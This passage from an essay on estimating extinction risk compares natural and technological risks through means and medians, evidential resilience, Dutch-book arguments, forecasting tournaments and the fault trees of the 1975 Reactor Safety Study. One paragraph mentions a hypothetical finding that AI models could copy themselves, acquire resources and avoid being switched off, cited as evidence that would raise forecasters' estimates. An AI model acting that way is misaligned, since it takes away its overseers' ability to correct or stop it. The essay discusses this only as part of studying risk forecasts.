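The person in this example has a median of 1% for technological risk but a mean of nearly 8%. The mean is higher because the true risk could exceed the median by much more than it could fall below it. A risk ten times the median would be 9 percentage points higher, while a risk one tenth of the median would be only 0.9 points lower. The lognormal formula gives a mean of 14%, but a curve this wide puts about 2% of its weight on probabilities above 1, which are impossible. Counting these as exactly 1 lowers the mean to 7.7%.

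Natural risk has a narrower distribution, and its mean is only about twice its median, at 1 in 5,200. The same set of beliefs therefore supports several different ratios:

| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Median of the ratio | 100 |
| Mean technological risk divided by mean natural risk | about 400 |
| Mean of the ratio | about 1,500 |

Which of these belongs in the comparison depends on what the spread represents. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, describe "second-order uncertainty", or uncertainty about the right probability to assign on the available evidence. If the spread represents this kind of uncertainty, the person's overall credence in a catastrophe is the mean, just as a forecaster torn between two values should report their average. A person who describes the risk as "about 1%, give or take a factor of ten" may have an overall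 credence close to 8%.

The correction does not automatically apply to surveys. The XPT's 3% is the median of single numbers given by individual people. If those people had already averaged over their own uncertainty, multiplying the result by eight would count that uncertainty twice.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, argues the opposite, that means are misleading. It used probabilities that 42 people interested in AI risk gave for six steps between the invention of human-level AI and an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the mean answers gave 18.7%. The essay then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had developed to study why we see no aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times.

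About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of the simulated risks was 1.6%, which the essay presents as the best estimate. One very low probability makes the product small, even if the probabilities at the other steps are high. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1%.

The essay uses an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander to show why a mean can mislead. In it, God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is 5 billion civilisations, but finding none would be unsurprising because there is a 50% chance of tails.

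The analogy works for the number of aliens, where the question is what we should expect to see, but a probability of catastrophe is different. If someone does not know which of the 5,000 simulated worlds they live in, their chance of a catastrophe is the average risk across all of them, which is still about 18.7% with independent draws. The essay shows that a person with this credence might well live in a fairly safe world, which is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it does not show that the credence should fall to 1.6%. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the smallest answers, and a single 0% would make it zero. That could not happen here because the essay had already changed every 0% to 1% to convert the probabilities to odds.

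The mean also has a weakness, because greater ignorance can make it larger. The next table changes only the error on technological risk, keeping both medians and the error on natural risk as before.

| Standard deviation of technological risk | Mean technological risk | Chance that it exceeds natural risk | Chance that it is at least 10 times natural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 1.9% | 99.8% | 92% |
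| 1 order of magnitude | 7.7% | 96% | 81% |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude | 16% | 90% | 74% |

As the person becomes less sure about technology, the ratio of the means rises from 100 to about 800, even though their confidence that technology is the greater danger falls. This happens because the median is held at 1%. Someone who knows very little could just as reasonably hold the mean at 1% and let the median drop. No data on AI catastrophes settle which of the two to hold fixed, and most published estimates aren't labelled as means or medians.

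### The nuclear illustration

The paper that derived the survival bound also tries to show that technological risk is above it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that estimating human-made risk "relies far more on speculation", but think that the little evidence available points to rates far above their limits. Their main illustration is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy thought the chance of nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction through nuclear winter, the risk in that year, using the lower of Kennedy's odds, was:

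1/3 × 0.1% ≈ 1 in 3,000

This is more than four times the most cautious survival limit, 1 in 14,000 a year, and more than 250 times the most optimistic, 1 in 870,000 a year.

The paper assumes, without giving a source, that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. The resulting risk exceeds the cautious limit as long as the true figure is at least about one in 4,800, but nobody knows whether it is. Climate modellers disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and so about how severe the famine would be. One team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, leaving around 3 billion alive. If 2% of full-scale wars would end human potential, as Ord guesses, the risk in 1962 was almost a hundred times the cautious limit, though his figure includes outcomes other than extinction.

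Kennedy's odds are also a judgement, from a man who was partly responsible for what happened next. He was better placed than almost anyone to know how close the two sides were to war, but he had only one such crisis to base his estimate on.

A larger problem is that the calculation compares what was probably the most dangerous year of the nuclear age with an average over 200,000 years. If a century contained one crisis as bad as 1962 and no other nuclear danger, its extinction risk would be 1 in 3,000, or 0.033%. This is well under the limits of 0.69% and 0.115% a century, and only about three times the tightest limit of 0.0115%. It would take about 21 such crises in a century to reach the most cautious limit of 0.69%.

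Quieter years carry some risk too, so 0.033% is too low given the other assumptions. The XPT medians for extinction by nuclear weapons by 2100 are 0.074% from superforecasters and 0.55% from nuclear experts, both still below 0.69%. The illustration supports the claim that human-made risk can exceed the natural limit for a year, but to show that the risk stays above that limit, one would need to know how often such years occur.

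The paper's other example is a "ballpark suggestion" from 2009 that there was a 1% chance of 20 degrees of global warming, enough to make most of the planet uninhabitable. The suggestion has no timeframe, so it can't be converted into a risk per century. It is also out of date, because climate scientists have since narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 degrees, which makes extreme outcomes less probable.

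### Evidential weight and resilience

The survival limit hardly changed while the climate estimate was losing support. A ratio cannot show this difference in the evidence behind the two numbers. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence the "weight" of an argument. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, he wrote, but it always adds weight, because it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* illustrates this with a weather report that tomorrow will not be windy. Anyone who hears the report should lower their probability of wind, but the new probability has more evidence behind it.

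Resilience is a related idea from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Schwarz defines it as "invariance under conditionalisation", which means that a resilient credence stays about the same when the person learns something new. Coins make it easy to measure. Take again the coin tossed 10,000 times, now with exactly 5,000 heads, and the bent coin that nobody has tossed. If every possible bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next toss is:

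(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

The probability of heads on the next toss is exactly 50% for both a well-tested coin and a new one. Suppose each then lands heads four times in a row, as in the example in Effective Altruism Concepts' *credal resilience*. The probability rises to 50.02% for the well-tested coin and to 83% for the new one.

The upper limit that our survival record sets on natural extinction risk changes little when new fossils turn up. The Moroccan remains lengthened the possible record of our species by more than half, but this lowered the limit by a factor of only 1.6. Another century of survival would lower it even less, since it would add only 0.05% to the record. However, the best estimate below that limit can still change tenfold with the choice of prior, and fossil evidence cannot show which prior is right.

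Recent forecasts about AI have been more like the new coin. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly updates its estimates of when certain kinds of AI will arrive. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they were "somewhat more confident" because of better models and evidence.

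Less than three months later, they changed their minds. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

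Until then Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" existing before 2029 at 50%. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the world's best human researchers. By 10 November everyone who wrote the update thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

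The episode also suggests that people can misjudge how resilient their own beliefs are. The group felt more confident in August, then made its largest revision of the year in November. Judging resilience requires forecasters to predict their own future beliefs, and they can be wrong about those as well as about AI.

An earlier date for powerful AI does not necessarily imply a higher probability of catastrophe, though. Someone who already expected such AI well before 2100 could bring the date forward by several years and leave their estimate for the century unchanged. Lifland and colleagues think the earlier date makes matters worse, because companies are not on track to make such a system share human aims. The superforecasters in the XPT also roughly quadrupled their median estimate for extinction when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. But there is no agreed way to convert a two-year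 change in a timeline into a change in risk.

Estimates of the risk itself have so far changed surprisingly little, even after months of argument in the XPT and up to 100 hours of study per participant in the follow-up project. A credence that rests on little evidence will not necessarily change soon. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030, where any answer is speculative but further study is unlikely to change it much in the time available. This stability can also be a fault, if people ignore evidence that ought to change their estimates.

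### Reporting confidence separately

People often respond to weak evidence by giving a vaguer number. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that this throws information away without telling readers how unsure the forecaster is. "Roughly 10%" could mean a range as narrow as 9–11% or as wide as 1–30%. Rounding errors also carry through later calculations. If someone rounds a 12% chance of famine down to 10% and then multiplies it by other estimates, every later result is a sixth too low. Lewis notes that even mediocre forecasters become measurably less accurate when their answers are sorted into seven broad bins.

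His alternative is to state the exact estimate and how far more work would probably move it. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan at 12%, and add that five more hours of work would probably change this by 6 percentage points. Another option is to predict what a better forecaster would say, such as that the superforecasters' median would be between 0% and 45%. This distinguishes cases that look the same as bare probabilities. A person may give a 50% chance that a coin will land heads, and a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town they have never heard of. Thinking harder will not change the first figure, but a few seconds online will move the second to almost 0% or 100%.

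One of Lewis's suggested wordings needs care. He imagines someone who gives a probability of 0.37 and expects that an hour's thought would move it "up or down by a factor of 2". If both directions were equally likely, the average of the later estimates would be:

(0.74 + 0.185) / 2 ≈ 0.46

A person who expects their later estimate to average 0.46 should say 0.46 now. The original 0.37 makes sense only if halving is twice as likely as doubling. The same problem applies to an AI risk estimate of "1%, within a factor of ten", so a report of resilience should also state whether the central number is a mean or a median.

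Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish three parts of confidence in an estimate: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information is likely to change the estimate. They consider evidence more reliable the less the conclusion depends on the analyst's prior. By that standard, the upper limit on natural extinction risk inferred from humanity's survival so far rests on reliable evidence, while most estimates of AI risk do not.

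| | Natural extinction risk | Extinction risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of evidence | Strong for the ceiling; the best estimate depends on the prior | Weak; most estimates rely heavily on prior beliefs |
| Range of opinion in the XPT | Nearly equal group medians for causes other than disease, but individuals differed by orders of magnitude | Group medians eight times apart, and slightly more disagreement among individuals |
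| Response to new information | New fossils move the ceiling very little | Timelines moved sharply in 2026; debate barely moved risk estimates |

These parts can matter in different ways. The head of the CIA team searching for Osama bin Laden put the chance that he was living in a particular compound in Pakistan at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. In autumn 2010 President Obama asked for more information before deciding what to do. By the following spring intelligence officers had run out of practical ways to get more, and Obama ordered the raid. The evidence was still circumstantial and his advisers still disagreed, but he had less to gain by waiting.

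George W. Bush made the opposite decision in 2007, when he chose not to attack a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. His analysts were almost certain that it was part of a weapons programme, but they could not find the other parts, so the CIA's director gave him the judgement "with low confidence". The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, which left time to learn more. A single probability for each site would have made the Syrian case look at least as strong as the Pakistani one.

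Readers seem able to use this extra information. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security officials short scenarios, including a hostage rescue in which the chance that the hostages were present was either 60% or 75%. They also varied the reliability of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more. Each affected the officials' evaluations differently. In a second experiment, 1,000 untrained people recruited online could tell these three factors apart when making political forecasts. Neither experiment involved probabilities near 1 in 10,000, which people find much harder to handle.

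The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already asks its authors to rate the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts when they state their confidence in a finding. A 2025 Cambridge review of possible causes of human extinction does something similar in words, without dividing one risk by another. It describes extinction from natural causes as extremely unlikely and says the data on them are more robust. It reports far greater uncertainty about human-made threats and leaves open how plausible they are as causes of extinction. On AI, it cites a large survey in which between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something equally bad. It also notes that many leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

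Describing probabilities in words can also mislead, however. The review uses "extremely low" for the chance of extinction from natural causes, and also quotes it as one assessment of the chance from an engineered disease, alongside Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. A reader cannot tell whether the two probabilities are the same or differ by a factor of a hundred.

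## The reply that judgement cannot be avoided

People who call a risk "extremely low" have still judged how likely it is, even if nobody else can tell what number they have in mind. Defenders of numerical estimates go further and argue that anyone who must act on a risk already relies on a rough estimate of it, so refusing to state a number hides the estimate without removing it. Mauricio, a student of political science, economics and philosophy, made this argument to Masrani in *Response to 'Philosophy of Probability II'*. Whether we pack an umbrella depends on how likely we think rain is, and Mauricio doubts that people can decide any other way.

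### What a choice reveals

Suppose a government can pay £1 million for a safeguard that would halve the chance of a disaster costing £1 billion. If *p* is the chance of the disaster without the safeguard, the expected saving is 0.5 × *p* × £1 billion, which exceeds the price if *p* is above the break-even probability of 0.2%. If the government cares only about these costs and buys the safeguard, it is acting as if *p* is at least 0.2%. If it would refuse to pay £10 million for the same safeguard, it is also acting as if *p* is below 2%. Together, these choices imply a probability between 0.2% and 2%, even though no official has written one down.

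But observers can work out this range only if they know the officials' other assumptions. If the officials value the loss at £10 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.02%. If they think the safeguard would remove only a twentieth of the risk, it rises to 2%. They may also have bought the safeguard to please voters or comply with a law, in which case observers can infer almost nothing about *p* from the purchase.

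A choice between two extinction risks removes one of these unknowns, because the loss is the same in both cases. Suppose £1 million could either halve natural risk, *N*, or cut technological risk, *T*, by 1%. Spending it on technology makes sense if 0.01*T* is greater than 0.5*N*, which means *T* is more than 50 times *N*, and spending it on natural risk makes sense if *T* is less than that. Either decision implies a limit on the ratio that critics call meaningless. However, if the money would cut technological risk by only 0.1%, the threshold becomes 500, which means that much of the judgement is about how well the safeguards work rather than the size of the risks.

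A choice also does not show that anyone holds the belief it implies. A council that has never thought about asteroids spends nothing on them, and so does a council that has studied them and decided the danger is negligible. The argument is still right that doing nothing has consequences too, and that anyone who defends doing nothing has to say something about how large the risk is.

Critics of numerical estimates make such judgements themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must prioritise, and observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Masrani wrote that conflicts between ideas had brought humanity closest to extinction so far, and that we could reasonably expect the same in future. He suggested that the Future of Humanity Institute would achieve more by finding ways to stop these conflicts turning violent. He gave no probabilities, but his advice makes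 sense only if violent conflict is a large part of the danger or is unusually easy to reduce.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A second argument is meant to show that rational people must have numerical credences that obey the laws of probability. It uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. This can't be right, because she is an astrophysicist in every case where she is both. The argument assumes that a person's credences set the prices they will bet at. Joachim should therefore be willing to pay £60 for a bet that pays £100 if Sarah is both, and to accept £30 for a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. The table shows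 his gains and losses.

| Sarah is | Bet he bought | Bet he sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An astrophysicist and an activist | +£40 | −£70 | −£30 |
| An astrophysicist only | −£60 | −£70 | −£130 |
| Not an astrophysicist | −£60 | +£30 | −£30 |

Someone who thought human extinction caused by AI was more likely than human extinction from any cause would be making the same mistake.

Accuracy arguments reach a similar conclusion without money. Masrani's example in *The Credence Assumption* is a person who gives a 90% probability to a claim and also to its opposite. One of the two must be true, so the person's total Brier penalty (the squared distance of each credence from the truth) is always:

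(1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.9)² = 0.82

Giving each claim 50% would have a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, whichever was true. The original credences are "accuracy-dominated", meaning another set is certain to be more accurate. On the usual ways of scoring accuracy, a set of credences is accuracy-dominated if and only if it breaks the laws of probability.

Masrani replies that both arguments assume what they need to prove, that every belief has a number. He traces this assumption to Cox's theorem, which shows that any measure of belief that meets certain conditions must behave like a probability. The first condition is that a single real number can represent each belief. This implies that for any two claims, either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible. Someone who thinks the risks from AI and supervolcanoes are incomparable would reject this implication.

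Dutch-book and accuracy arguments do not rest on Cox's theorem, but Masrani is right that they also start from numerical credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* lists other ways to represent what a person thinks, such as a plain set of beliefs, or a set ordered by how readily the person would give each one up. A person can also avoid a guaranteed loss without a precise credence. Suppose someone will pay at most £1 for a bet that pays £100 if there is an AI catastrophe, and will sell that bet only for £10 or more. No bookmaker can guarantee them a loss by buying and selling this bet, and their prices show only that their credence is between 1% and 10%.

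Governments can't refuse to take part in the same way, since they either regulate AI or leave it alone. But this is the argument from choices again, and it supports a rough range, not a precise number.

### What coherence leaves open

Joachim can repair his beliefs by raising one credence, lowering the other, or doing some of both. The Dutch book contains no information about Sarah, so it can't show him which of these to do. Masrani quotes the physicist David Wallace on this limit. Under decision theory, a person can want to jump into an alligator pit without being irrational, but if they prefer alligator pits to the beach, and the beach to snake pits, they must prefer alligator pits to snake pits.

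The same is true of extinction risk. A person who gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and its absence a 90% chance is coherent, and so is a person who gives them 0.00001% and 99.99999%. Neither is vulnerable to a Dutch book or accuracy-dominated, although their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a million.

Masrani also argues that calculating expected value can't be the basis of all decisions. To choose between coffee and tea by expected value, a person must first list the options and their possible consequences, decide how likely each consequence is, choose a form for the function that measures value, and assign the values. If each of these decisions needed its own expected value calculation, the person could never finish choosing.

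The regress shows that judgement comes before the calculation, as the defenders of credences said. This counts against anyone who presents the result as a substitute for judgement. The calculation can still be useful, because a person can make the early decisions by ordinary reflection and then use arithmetic to check what follows from them.

Masrani treats probability as a tool to use when it helps. In his response to critics, he says it is useful to assume that a die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on four, but we might assume something else if the die fell in sand. He thinks such assumptions must be defended with data or physical theory, and that neither is available for humanity's long-term future. Like Popper's argument, this standard rules out confidently low estimates of AI risk as well as Ord's 1 in 10.

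His own alternative is criticism. For important decisions he talks to people, asks for advice and looks for new options, then tries to find faults in each idea. He adds that criticism isn't arbitrary, and gives the example of someone telling their family that they have taken up drink-driving. This is good advice, but the family would object because they think a crash is too likely. Criticising a decision about risk usually involves some estimate of the risk.

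Mauricio asks Masrani what to do when the best explanation implies safety but the second-best implies serious danger. Masrani answers that we can't improve explanations by averaging them, or physicists would average quantum mechanics and general relativity. But a doctor can weigh two possible diagnoses without averaging them. If a patient might have a harmless virus or meningitis, the doctor considers how likely meningitis is and how bad it would be to miss it, and may start treatment before knowing the answer.

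### What numbers make possible

Stating probabilities may make disagreements easier to settle, even if people could make decisions without stating them. Verbal estimates are a poor alternative when readers understand the words differently. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) compared official lists of probability phrases with lists based on how people use the words. Readers understood the evidence-based lists better than those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and of American and British intelligence bodies. But even an evidence-based list requires someone to assign a range of numbers to each phrase.

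Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, made a similar point in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They had called a risk "negligible", and she thought probabilities would let people discuss such claims more precisely. She imagined a sceptic who put existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, but gave such an attack only a 1% chance.

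Her example shows the value of numbers in a way she probably did not intend, because the sceptic's beliefs are incoherent. If all the forecasts cover the same period, the chance of an attack followed by an existential catastrophe is:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's estimate of the total existential risk from AI. The sceptic must start with a higher estimate, raise it less after an attack, or think an attack less likely. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had said only that the risk was tiny but that a cyberattack would be worrying.

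The follow-up to the XPT produced a real case of the same kind. In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Karger said that the sceptics would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this roughly a 1% chance of happening by 2030. These numbers are coherent, and by giving them the sceptics said in advance what they would count as evidence against their estimate.

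Numbers also let forecasters combine scattered information and record how it changes. Hickman's example is a Metaculus question from December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. On 9 February, Al Jazeera still published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". But Hickman chose this one success after the event, and the question was soon resolved, so it provides little evidence that a crowd can estimate extinction risk.

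Karger makes a more limited case that depends less on the forecasts being accurate. He says that people debating AI policy, including at congressional hearings, assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. A published set of probabilities gives them a starting point, even if both the experts and the superforecasters are wrong. A reader can say they are much less worried than the experts and explain why. He compares this to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has regularly asked for predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s.

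Extinction forecasts can track opinion as inflation forecasts do, but they can't be used to correct it in the same way. Economists soon learn what inflation was and can see whose forecasts were wrong. A long series of extinction forecasts would show whether people had become more worried, but not whether the added worry was justified. Karger himself says there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts are useful to decision-makers than for forecasts from models and data.

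### The authority of a number

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people trust a risk estimate more once it is expressed as a number. Most familiar probabilities come from data, so readers may assume that a guess does too. They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned companies from releasing AI models openly would have to justify the ban to those who lost out, and a forecaster's unexplained 10% estimate would not be enough.

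They are right to demand reasons, but a government that left out the number would still have to persuade the public that the danger was large enough to justify the ban. Karger partly agrees with them, since he thinks policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers and easier to rely on analysts who explain how something might happen.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether numbers create false confidence, using survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. This is the opposite of what we would expect if numbers made weak evidence look strong.

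The people who made the estimates, by contrast, became more overconfident when they gave probabilities as numbers, especially the least accurate among them. This is the more worrying result for extinction risk, where forecasters never find out that they were overconfident. Training can help with more ordinary judgements. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

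The experiments did not examine what happens after a famous person publishes an estimate. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) observe that journalists and policymakers often welcome figures from well-known academics. People seem to accept one prominent person's number more easily than a collective estimate based on more information.

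Later forecasters may also stay close to published figures. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a particular danger for reciprocal scoring. Now that the XPT medians are public, people paid to predict each other's answers in a new tournament could repeat those medians. Withholding earlier estimates until participants have made their own would reduce the problem, but few people who know the subject are likely to have missed Ord's estimate of 1 in 10.

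### Whether other methods avoid judgement

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Of their sources, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. They then informally rated ten methods, and the table gives their ratings for six.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
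|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Bayesian networks (linked conditional probabilities) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

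No method does well on everything. Beard and colleagues recommended more structured discussion, especially about AI, where most researchers had used simple surveys. The XPT used structured discussion two years later, but its participants still disagreed by orders of magnitude after months of argument.

Models don't remove judgement either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that safety measures would then fail to contain it, but the results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Judgement affects the natural side of the comparison too. Researchers who study existential risk often cite an estimate of supervolcano eruption frequency that many volcanologists consider pessimistic.

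Some people would prefer to rank the risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* points out that there is a middle ground between exact measurement and none. Forecasters might agree on the order of three risks, or on whether the gaps between them are equal, without agreeing that one is ten times as large as another. A ranking is enough to support the weakest form of the dominance claim, but it still requires a judgement about which risk is largest, which is the judgement in dispute.

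Scenarios can make the reasons for a judgement clearer. Beard and colleagues report that David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. They tended to reject the idea, so he asked what fundamental reason made it impossible and what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one expert still thought it was impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always stop it. Others could check this argument against past outbreaks. However, repeatedly asking people to imagine a disaster may also make it seem more likely to them, and somebody has to choose the scenarios and decide when the list is complete.

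When evidence is weak, a range represents it better than a single number, but someone has to choose where the range ends. A range from 0% to 100% is certain to contain the right answer but is useless. Another method is to record how much each piece of evidence supports a claim and how much it supports the opposite, and to assign the rest to neither. In an example from Beard and colleagues, evidence of human adaptability might give 30% support to our surviving another thousand years and 10% to our dying out, leaving 60% for neither. The 60% shows how much the evidence leaves open, but the 30% and 10% are still judgements.

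Combining several people's estimates requires another decision. The two groups in the XPT follow-up put extinction risk from AI at around 25% and 0.1%. The simple average is about 12.6%, but the geometric mean is 1.6%. The geometric mean of the odds, which readers of *'Dissolving' AI Risk* debated using, gives 1.8%. Medians can also be inconsistent with each other even when each person's beliefs are consistent. The superforecasters' medians for the five causes in the XPT table add up to 0.47%, less than half their median of 1% for all causes. The difference may reflect other dangers they expected, or it may come from taking medians.

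Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He notes that the methods with the best results are generally the hardest to use, and argues that the effort is worthwhile only if the result could change a decision. For example, if an action reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers are also often more interested in what an analyst has learned about a danger than in the final probability.

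Baum's exception covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because most precautions take money or time that people could use elsewhere. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off between quality and ease but thought researchers could easily improve on both. For example, researchers could explain how they reached a number and how uncertain they are about it. This takes little work, but Beard and colleagues suspect that researchers often avoid it because it makes their estimates easier to criticise.

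### From some judgement to a particular figure

Defenders of numbers sometimes move from "we must assign a probability" to a claim about what the probability is. *The Credence Assumption* quotes a commenter, Elliott Thornley, who says that people must assign probabilities to claims about the future or be vulnerable to Dutch books. He adds that "all reasonable-seeming probability assignments" support efforts to improve the long-term future. The Dutch book argument doesn't support this second claim, because coherence doesn't determine which assignments are reasonable.

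In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, David Thorstad calls a related reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He had argued that several claims behind longtermism were implausible to begin with and had too little supporting evidence. One was the "time of perils" hypothesis, that extinction risk is unusually high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that the hypothesis doesn't need to be probable, since even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes would be enough.

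Thorstad objects that this reply assumes the claims deserve a substantial probability and doesn't directly answer his reasons for doubting them. Even a 1% probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 would be 50,000 times Thorstad's own estimate. Both estimates are coherent, so choosing between them requires evidence and arguments about AI.

Making a decision also does not require a precise estimate. The government that was offered a £1 million safeguard had to judge only whether the risk was above 0.2%, and would have made the same choice at 0.5% or 5%. If it chose between the natural and technological safeguards, it had to judge whether technological risk was more than 50 times natural risk. It could do this without accepting Ord's factor of a thousand or any other published ratio, and having to choose would not make those ratios more reliable.

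## Earlier technological risk estimates that experience has tested

In 1975, American companies were running about 50 large nuclear power plants, none of which had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident. This record was too short to show how likely a serious accident was, so any estimate had to rely on models and judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first full-scale attempt at such an estimate. Reactors have since run long enough to test part of it.

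### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of 60 people for three years. They estimated that a reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of its core overheating and melting. They used weather and population data to estimate how many people such accidents would kill, and compared the results with more familiar dangers.

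| Event in the United States | Chance per year of killing 1,000 or more people |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 50 |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Historical records could supply the figures for common disasters. No meteorite had ever killed 1,000 Americans, so the team calculated that risk with methods similar to those it used for reactors.

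People at the time objected to such comparisons much as Masrani later objected to comparing AI safety with malaria nets. According to *WASH-1400*, Bartel's (2016) history of the study, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, Dixy Lee Ray, presented its first results to Congress in 1974. She suggested that a major accident was about as likely as getting four of a kind at poker twice. Critics replied that the odds of a poker hand are known far more precisely than those of a reactor accident.

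The comparison also depended on which deaths the team counted, because the table covers only people who would die soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, so probably thousands in all. With 100 reactors, the chance of an accident at least that bad is 1 in 10,000 a year. If most of those cancers were fatal, counting them would make a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people about 100 times as likely as the meteorite.

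### How fault trees work

Rasmussen's team had no record of core melts, but it had data on how often pumps, valves and operators fail. It combined these data using fault trees. To build one, engineers start with a failure they want to avoid, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and work backwards to everything that could cause it.

Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and either can do the job alone. Cooling is lost if both pumps fail, so multiplying their failure probabilities gives 1 in 10,000. It is also lost if a shared valve sticks, which happens 1 time in 10,000. Since either problem is enough, adding the two probabilities gives a total of about 1 in 5,000.

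An event tree works forwards from an initial fault. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the cooling system then fails 1 time in 5,000, this route leads to a core melt once in 5 million years. Adding up all the routes gives the total risk.

The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. If a careless maintenance crew disables both 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing cooling rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 830. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The total will also be too low if the team overlooks a route.

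In the 1960s a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower rate, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first catastrophe. The Atomic Energy Commission decided not to rely on the estimate, and attributed its large error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures.

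### The review and the regulator's response

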